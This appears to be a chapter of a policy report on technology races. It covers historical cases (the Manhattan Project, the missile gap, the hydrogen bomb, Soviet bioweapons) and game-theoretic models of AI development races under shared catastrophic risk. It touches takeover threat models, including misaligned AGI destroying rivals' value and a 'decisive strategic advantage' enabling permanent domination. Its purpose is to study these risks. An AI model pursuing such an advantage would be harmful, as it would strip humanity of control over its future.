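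Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working at the Los Alamos laboratory, was the only scientist who left once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he was writing four decades later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. The project didn't slow down when its original reason disappeared. The United States used the bomb on Japan, whose own programme had grown to about 100 researchers, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

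Belfield estimates that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. (Ord says a two-thousandth, but his spending figure of $1.8 billion over three years works out to nearly 0.3% of GDP a year.) Belfield thinks the fear of Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though this is a guess that nobody can check. A more certain effect of racing Germany is that the United States did much of the Soviet Union's research for it. Soviet spies inside the project passed on its designs, which helped the Soviet Union to test its own bomb four years after the war.

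### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause more, the fire would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, took a train to tell the physicist Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's reaction: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided that the German threat forced them to continue while they tried to quantify the risk.

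Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the calculation. Hot air would gain energy from fusion and lose it as X-rays, which pass straight through the atmosphere. The safety factor is

*S* = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

If *S* stays above 1, any burning dies out. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that *S* stays above 1 even on the pessimistic assumption that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. *S* falls as the air gets hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

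That report came a year after the first test, but the physicists had also made calculations before it. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought ignition very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that the physicists couldn't rule it out. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this, and the true rate was lower than the report had assumed.

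Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people checking the calculation wanted their country to have the bomb. He also points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force because scientists had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Bravo prediction was a best guess, whereas the ignition calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger. However, pessimistic numbers don't help if scientists leave out an important reaction, as they did in 1954.

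The chance of such a mistake can easily be larger than the risk that a calculation gives. Suppose the argument had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would have meant a one in 1,000 chance of ignition. The total risk was then at least one in 100,000, however small the risk if the argument was sound. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected loss would have been at least 23,000 lives, without counting future generations. These inputs are invented, and Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible. But if the risk was anywhere near this size, a second, independent team would have been worth paying for.

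Germany had surrendered by the time of the first atomic test, on 16 July 1945, so waiting for better measurements would not have risked losing the race with Germany that the scientists had joined. But a delay might have led to many deaths in the war with Japan. Igniting the atmosphere would also have been a catastrophe for both sides, so warning the Germans would have made sense if the danger had been real, although it would have revealed the project.

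German scientists had thought of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased. Belfield lists this among the reasons for the German decision. In Speer's account, though, Hitler already saw little value in the research and joked about the danger.

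### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American ICBM tests failed that year. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

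*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records different agencies' forecasts from a year earlier. A September 1961 memo in the State Department's historical records gives the official estimate from June 1961 and describes it as probably too high.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
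| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Revised estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Number deployed, according to Belfield | 4 |

The United States had about 40 at the time. Belfield takes the figure of four from Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Ellsberg remembered the revised estimate as four, but the declassified text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* gives 10–25 launchers. If the true number was four, even the estimate that ended belief in the missile gap was several times too high.

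The forecasts also matched the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest forecast, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Many people sincerely believed the forecasts, though. Ellsberg and another young analyst at RAND didn't join its generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

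An essay in the CIA (1975) files attributes the dispute to missing information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs supplied in late 1961. American satellites had begun to photograph the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961, four years after the scare began, the intelligence agencies could count 39 launching operations that year at the main Soviet test range. They wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) that they had a firmer basis for their estimates than ever before.

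Belfield estimates that the missile gap scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. That seems too long for the technology, because the American Atlas missile had had top priority since 1955, but it may be about right for the build-up. The United States deployed more than 1,000 ICBMs, most of them after it knew that the gap was imaginary. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was ahead. Belfield thinks this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. By mid-1964 the Soviet Union had 205–235 launchers, according to State Department records, and the race had become real.

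American intelligence had also overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet. In the mid-1950s it predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviets had 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total.

### The hydrogen bomb

Washington also had a recent reason to worry about underestimating the Soviet Union. American experts had thought the Soviets would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, and they were wrong by almost four years, according to Houghton's dissertation on atomic intelligence. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, started an argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion. The Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that one hydrogen bomb could obliterate 100 or more square miles, according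 to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

The Atomic Energy Commission first asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and consulted military leaders and the commission's intelligence staff (General Advisory Committee, 1949). All eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and six thought the United States should never build it. Those six wrote that "the extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage (Oppenheimer, 1949, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*).

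The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a proposal that all countries pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test, and the United States could respond to a violation with the atomic bombs it already had.

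Teller wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. Truman reasoned similarly. At a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Soviets could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he announced that work would go ahead. Oppenheimer changed his mind about the bomb after Teller's work in 1951 showed that it was feasible, largely because he thought a Soviet one was inevitable, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*.

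This time the rival was trying to build the weapon. Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the late 1940s, before Truman decided to pursue it. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, about three years after the Americans. Officials in 1950 were right that the Soviets would build one but had little idea how long it would take.

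*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), by Herbert York, argues that the committee's advice was basically correct. York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he wasn't hostile to such bombs. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up before the Soviets had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten it. In the meantime the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it tested an atomic bomb with a force of 500 kilotons, enough to destroy almost any city. York's argument depends on the Americans building faster than the Soviets, so the weaker side in a race couldn't safely follow the same advice.

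The dispute over a missed opportunity is mainly about 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged the government to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and offer the Soviets a ban on such tests. Neither side could rely on an untested design or hide an explosion of that size, so a side that cheated would have gained only the time the other needed to prepare its own test. Bush later called the decision to go ahead a grave error.

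The best evidence against him comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident. He wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and wouldn't have stopped its own work. He was in a better position to know than any American. But he was describing the response to a halt in research, which, unlike a ban on tests, the Soviets couldn't have verified. Stalin also died in March 1953, four months after the American test. A ban may have been unlikely, but if the United States had proposed one and the Soviets had refused, it would have lost only a few months.

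### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into what Belfield calls the largest in history.

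He attributes this at least partly to another misjudgement. The Soviets believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. The Americans made the opposite mistake and expected the Soviets to comply. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but couldn't prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

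Trusting the Biological Weapons Convention was naive, but Nixon renounced the weapons more than two years before anyone signed it, and his main reasons applied whatever the Soviets did. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. They are also fairly cheap, so further American research might have helped poorer countries learn to threaten the United States. The government continued its research on vaccines and other defences.

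Matching the Soviet programme would have gained the United States little, because anthrax weapons don't protect anyone from an anthrax attack. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, restraint was probably the better choice even when the rival raced. American governments seem to have agreed, since they didn't restart their own weapons programme when they learnt the truth about the Soviet one.

By acting first, Nixon may have given up leverage that might have secured inspections, though the Soviets resisted nearly all inspections on their territory until the mid-1980s. American restraint also left an unlikely but serious danger in place. Soviet scientists worked on smallpox and plague, and an escape could have killed people far beyond the Soviet Union. But an American programme would not have removed that danger, and it would have created another possible source of an escape.

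### How sure a country should be before it races

Suppose *q* is the probability that a rival is really racing. Holding back against a real racer costs *L*, and racing against nobody costs *W*. Racing has the lower expected cost when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If *L* is nine times *W*, a country should race whenever *q* exceeds 10%. A nuclear monopoly for Hitler would have been so terrible that Compton was probably right to urge speed in 1942, even though he was wrong about Germany. By late 1944 *q* was far lower, but Groves still wanted certainty, which makes sense only if racing against nobody does no harm. In practice, *W* includes the harm from developing a dangerous weapon sooner, teaching the next rival how to build it, and frightening an opponent into racing, as well as any added risk of a shared catastrophe.

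Better information can therefore be valuable, but how quickly it arrives depends on how visible the rival's work is. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test within days. The Allies took about two and a half years to learn that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. Dispelling the belief in a missile gap took about four years, and confirming the Soviet biological programme took nearly 20. Satellite photographs were little help with the biological programme because a vaccine factory looks much like one that makes germ weapons. A country that can detect the decisive step in time can hold back and still respond if the rival goes ahead, but otherwise it has to ask whether matching the rival would protect it at all.

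These cases can't show that countries usually overestimate their rivals. Even if all four had been overestimates, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if errors in each direction were equally likely. The cases also aren't independent, because they all involve the United States, and the surprise of 1949 made its officials more afraid of later surprises. Belfield collected mistaken races to warn people worried about AI against assuming that China is racing, and he acknowledges cases where intelligence was right or too complacent. But in two of his cases, assuming the worst about a rival led to dangerous weapons sooner, so that assumption isn't always the cautious choice.

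## Mathematical models of races with a shared risk of catastrophe

A country that is certain its rival is racing must still decide whether to race. Suppose two sides are tied in a race to build a technology, and the winner gets a prize worth 10. Building it hastily carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 100, whoever caused it.

If the rival will build it anyway, a side that stops gives up the prize but still faces the disaster, so stopping is worth −0.1 × 100 = −10. A side that races faces the same disaster and has an even chance of the prize, so racing is worth 5 − 10 = −5. If the disaster would cost 1,000 instead, stopping is worth −100 and racing −95. Racing stays ahead by 5 however large the disaster is, because the expected loss stands on both sides of the comparison and cancels. (This assumes the winner gets the prize even if disaster follows. Otherwise racing leads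 by 4.5.)

This argument for racing holds even if everyone accepts the danger, but it assumes that joining the race adds nothing to the risk. Suppose a second racer raises the risk from 10% to 12%, and a disaster means a loss of *D*. Racing is then worth 5 − 0.12*D* and stopping −0.1*D*, so stopping is better if *D* exceeds 250. In the earlier payoff table, restraint likewise became the best choice because a race doubled the risk.

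The argument also requires that the rival will build whatever the other side does. Go back to a risk of 10% and a loss of 100, and suppose that one side's restraint brings the other's. Stopping is then worth 0 and racing −5, so stopping wins at once. The rival's restraint doesn't have to be certain, either. If the rival follows with probability *p*, stopping is worth −0.1(1 − *p*)*D*, which is better than racing when

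*p* > 50/*D*.

If the disaster would bring a loss of 100, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival follows is above 50%. With a loss of 1,000, the chance need only be above 5%. A larger disaster therefore strengthens the case for stopping if the rival might follow, but makes no difference if it never will.

### Racing to the precipice

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of teams that give up safety to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the set-up. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that no disaster follows.

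A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster, as the United States did with Chinese dominance in the example from *The Manhattan Trap*.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which teams choose without knowing anybody's capability, including their own. Suppose they all choose the same *s*, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount δ. The cut raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its victory is now less safe by δ. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so in equilibrium

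*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or 1 if that is smaller.

With two teams, μ = 1 and complete enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and there is no risk. Doubling μ instead has the same effect, because when teams differ more in skill, a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins.

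Information makes the race more dangerous in this example. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the one behind will drop all safety precautions, since losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can then set its safety level no higher than its lead in capability. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average risk of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when neither team knows either capability. The risk is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability.

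Teams in this model choose once and at the same time, so they cannot react to each other. The model therefore fits the short final stage of a race better than a race lasting years.

### When a larger disaster doesn't deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the cancellation to two countries that could each deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system does what its makers intended and yields a value *V*, of which the other country gets a share *S*. Otherwise both countries lose *D*. The payoffs are

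leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both, so it drops out when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π],

which doesn't contain *D*. But deploying is worth more than nothing only when *V* exceeds

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π].

Between these two values, each country would rather deploy at an expected loss than let the other go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

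Suppose deployment costs 1, works as intended 90% of the time, and gives the follower nothing. If a disaster costs 100, the region runs from *V* = 1.1 to *V* = 12.2. If it costs 1,000, the region runs from 1.1 to 112. A worse disaster doesn't change the lower limit, above which the countries race, but it widens the range in which racing is irrational for the two together. A more likely disaster restrains them slightly. If deployment works only half the time, the lower limit rises from 1.1 to 2, because the prize is less likely to materialise.

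Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains. The prospect of disaster is therefore a reason only against striking. With AGI, holding back doesn't protect a country if its rival deploys.

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case where nobody deploys. In the suicide region, the leader by definition expects a loss, so a country that knew its rival would wait would do better to wait too. Tan argues that the race is already under way and that the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The conclusion depends on this assumption about the rival. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race does, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first.

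Tan's static comparison leaves out a better defence. Suppose the value of AGI keeps rising, so that deploying first will eventually be profitable. Each country would then rather deploy slightly before that date, at a small loss, than be the follower, who faces all of the danger without getting the prize. The other country, expecting this, would deploy slightly earlier still. The date moves earlier until leading is no better than following, which is the bottom of the suicide region. This version doesn't need to assume that the rival will rush, but both countries must expect that somebody will eventually deploy and that the winner won't share.

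The disaster no longer cancels out if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes that its own system would work as intended 90% of the time and its rival's only 80%. Then leading is worth an extra 0.1 × *D*, so the worse the disaster, the stronger the case for going first. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified their companies' speed in roughly this way. Two rivals can both reason like this, even though at most one of them is actually the more careful one. By the same formula, a country that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it win.

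Tan's remedies show how strong the pressure is in this model. A regulator could make the leader post a bond and forfeit it for deploying an unsafe system, but to correct the incentive fully, the bond would have to be worth 2*D*, twice the harm global ruin would do to one country. The alternative is to guarantee the follower a share of the prize, which would have to be 48% in the example with a disaster of 100.

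Tan supports the theory by pointing out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. That is weak evidence, because they would have done the same if their leaders didn't believe the warnings.

### Rivals who can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion by letting rivals see and respond to each other's choices. Each of two firms can change its speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

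The mathematics is simple if the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose both firms pace, which here means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. They face no risk, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). With a discount rate *r*, each unit of current profit is worth

1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but disaster threatens at rate λ, so the value is

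1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below that cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing if they start level, because either would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

Permanent mutual racing is also an equilibrium if λ is below a higher cutoff of (1 − *g*)α, which is the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. This cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down alone doesn't get the benefit of slower progress by its rival, which compensates each firm for lost growth when both slow down. Once λ is above the cutoff, a leader would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival who always races, so permanent mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

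Between the two cutoffs, pacing and racing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Risk in the example rises with distance from safety, but it affects the value of racing as a constant risk of 0.9 would. If the firms start level, mutual pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and mutual racing is worth 0.345. A firm with a small lead that tries pacing against a rival that never slows, and goes back to racing once caught, gets 0.340. This is only about 1.5% less than it would get by racing, but the difference is enough to keep a purely self-interested firm racing if it is sure the rival won't respond.

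The cancellation can still occur in this model. If two firms are level and one will never slow down, the other can't reduce the risk by stopping, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. The result changes because a firm that is alone in front has its own reasons to slow down. At high risk, a profit-maximising firm wouldn't race forever, so its rival shouldn't expect it to.

Two qualifications make this result less reassuring for AI. First, if safety starts far enough behind, waiting for it to catch up costs too much, and the leader races forever even when the risk is high. Second, the risk counts as high only relative to the profits from speed, which may be enormous. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the loss of future profits. Firms that also cared about the people harmed would pace more readily.

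Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can build a lead that its rival can no longer undo. With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm's own progress would multiply its profits by 3.4. At a risk of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09 units, in which profits would grow by only 19%. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Above the higher cutoff, pacing holds for any lag, because no firm wants to get ahead of safety even in secret.

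*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops development cannot restart, and only development carries a risk of disaster. A firm should continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from the next step is larger than the chance that the step causes a disaster. If another month of progress would add 3% to profits, the firm continues when the risk is 2% and stops when it reaches 3%. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where, under this rule, it would stop if its rival had already stopped.

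If news of a stop travels very slowly, the same firms may race until disaster is certain. When trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop, this is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make firms less willing to stop, because each prefers to wait until it has seen the other do so. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

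### More competitors

The models so far have only two racers, except for Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies what happens as the number grows. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which helps it reach AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

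They also find a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each firm instead of a positive one, yet firms still race. The opening example gives a rough idea of why. Suppose each firm loses 30 in a disaster, so a 10% risk is an expected loss of 3. With three equal racers, each expects 3.3 from the prize, for a net gain of 0.3. With four, each expects 2.5, for a net loss of 0.5, but a firm that dropped out would still face the risk and expect to lose 3. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), saying that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

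Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. They make AGI safer when there are few firms, presumably because a firm that expects to gain has something to protect, and more dangerous when there are many. Limiting computing power, one of the most common proposals for slowing a race, could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with two or three developers.

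One firm's restraint can also help if the firm can convincingly commit to it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down in response, which may leave every firm better off. This would explain why competing companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone gives each company the slower race it prefers but can't get on its own.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

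*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most quantitative model. In it, three laboratories are trying to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three would have earned.

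Slower research gives safety researchers more time, so an extra month of delay usually removes some danger. Gan calls the amount it removes the value of a month, *V*, and measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing laboratory slows down until

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of what the industry stands to earn, and κ how strongly a month's lead improves the odds. Under a common rule set for the laboratories' joint benefit, they slow down until *V* = *r*.

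The two thresholds differ for two reasons. A laboratory that speeds up endangers what all three would earn but counts only its own loss, which turns *r* into *Nr*. It also reduces the others' chance of winning the prize, which adds κ(*N* − 1)π. In Gan's baseline, impatience accounts for 0.25% a month, the uncounted danger to others for 0.5%, and the contest for the prize for 7.5%. A racing laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes about 8.3% of hazard, 33 times what a common rule would require.

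| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Separate choices, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Removing the contest's reward for speed lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the laboratories instead start by counting all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that contributes only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, were three times as large.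 Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference, or 44% if full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

The 75% and the 18 months are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, then sets κ to the value that makes this the equilibrium. The large role of the contest therefore follows partly from that assumption. The calibration shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it isn't independent evidence that competition is that strong. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the uncounted danger alone would make laboratories race even faster than Gan assumes.

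The results on restraint are probably more useful than the decomposition. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitment. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can even make rivals speed up. With three laboratories, this happens if the prize is worth less than three times what each laboratory would keep without it.

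Greater safety effort also reduces the risk less than one might hope, because laboratories respond by putting more into capability as well. If every laboratory raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting the pace, to have little effect on speed.

Complete openness is the only other measure that slows the laboratories as much as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. But in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their publications would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model doesn't include.

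### Why the models disagree

Tan and the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh differ mostly on what a rival does when the other side slows down. If the rival's pace is fixed, the shared loss is the same whether or not the other side races, so racing is the better choice. The danger becomes a reason to slow down only if the rival responds. Gan's laboratories are in between, because they respond a little and each adds some danger of its own. This corresponds to the case in the opening example where the second racer raises the risk from 10% to 12%.

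The two models also differ in what they mean by greater danger. Tan makes the disaster larger while keeping its probability the same, whereas Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely while keeping the loss equal to the firm's future profits. Tan's finding that greater danger doesn't deter therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that it does. People who warn about AI usually mean that the loss would be vast and its probability uncertain, which is closer to Tan's case. But Tan's result that even a vast loss has no effect depends on the rival never responding.

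The cancellation also requires the loss to fall equally on both sides. Suppose that in the opening example the side that causes the disaster loses *X*, while the other side still loses 100. Each racer is equally likely to be the one that causes it, so racing is worth 5 − 0.1 × (0.5*X* + 50) = −0.05*X*. Stopping is still worth −10. A side therefore stops only if it would lose more than 200 by causing the disaster, twice what the other side would lose. Ordinary accidents often meet this condition, since a company whose product fails loses customers and pays damages while its competitors gain. Extinction doesn't, because everyone would lose equally. Competition should therefore give companies much stronger reasons to prevent small accidents than to prevent the largest ones, so a good record on small accidents is weak evidence of how they handle the risk of a catastrophe.

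The models' results on the effect of information also seem to conflict. In the solved example of *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are less safe when they know each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are mostly safer when they can see each other's progress. The results differ because the teams learn how close the race is when they have to choose, and can only respond by cutting safety, whereas the firms learn whether their rival has kept to a slower pace, and have time to respond if it hasn't. Tan thinks both effects would occur in turn. A country would have time to be careful if inspections showed that its rival was years from deploying, but might rush out something unsafe if they showed that the rival was weeks away. Inspections are therefore likely to do more good early in a race than at the end.

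The models also disagree on whether faster safety research reduces the pressure to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it does. If safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5 in their example, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant risk of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. In Gan's model, more productive safety research lowers the risk, but it also makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories race harder, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Differential technological development still helps in both models.

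### What nobody has measured

Every model in this section needs a probability of catastrophe, which people can only guess at. They know even less about how much one more developer raises that probability. For a developer deciding whether to stay in the race, this increase matters more than the total probability, yet hardly any surveys cover it. In the opening example, if the second racer adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability instead of 2, the loss from a catastrophe needed to justify stopping alone rises from 250 to 2,500.

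Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger either, though this determines how much a month of delay would help. If there were no learning in Gan's model, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, so racing laboratories would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Nobody knows how likely a rival would be to respond to restraint with restraint, or how much the rivals would mind losing to each other.

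Researchers could obtain some of the other inputs. Companies know how long they keep a new model in-house before releasing it, and could tell an outside evaluator. Economists could estimate how much an early lead is worth from how often customers switch to a later and better model. That would let researchers base Gan's κ on evidence for commercial competition, but not for a government that expects a lead in AGI to decide a war.

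## Whether keeping pace is worth the catastrophic risk

Competitors have to decide how fast to go before anyone has measured the risks. A game-theoretic model can show that two self-interested rivals would race, but not that either of them should, because its payoffs usually leave out most of the people a catastrophe would kill. Anyone advising a competitor has to say whose losses count and how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

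### The case for keeping pace

Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve world domination a "decisive strategic advantage." If AGI gives its controller this advantage, an authoritarian government that developed AGI first could defeat any army and use machines to watch and police its subjects. Past tyrannies have often ended because soldiers stopped obeying or a foreign power intervened, so a government safe from both might never fall.

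It may also be safer for a careful developer to stay ahead than to drop back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a lead gives the United States time to work on safety. A country two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety and still finish first. If it trails a careless leader, its caution may make little difference. Going slowly can also hold back safety research, because researchers learn a lot from the most capable systems and can use them as assistants.

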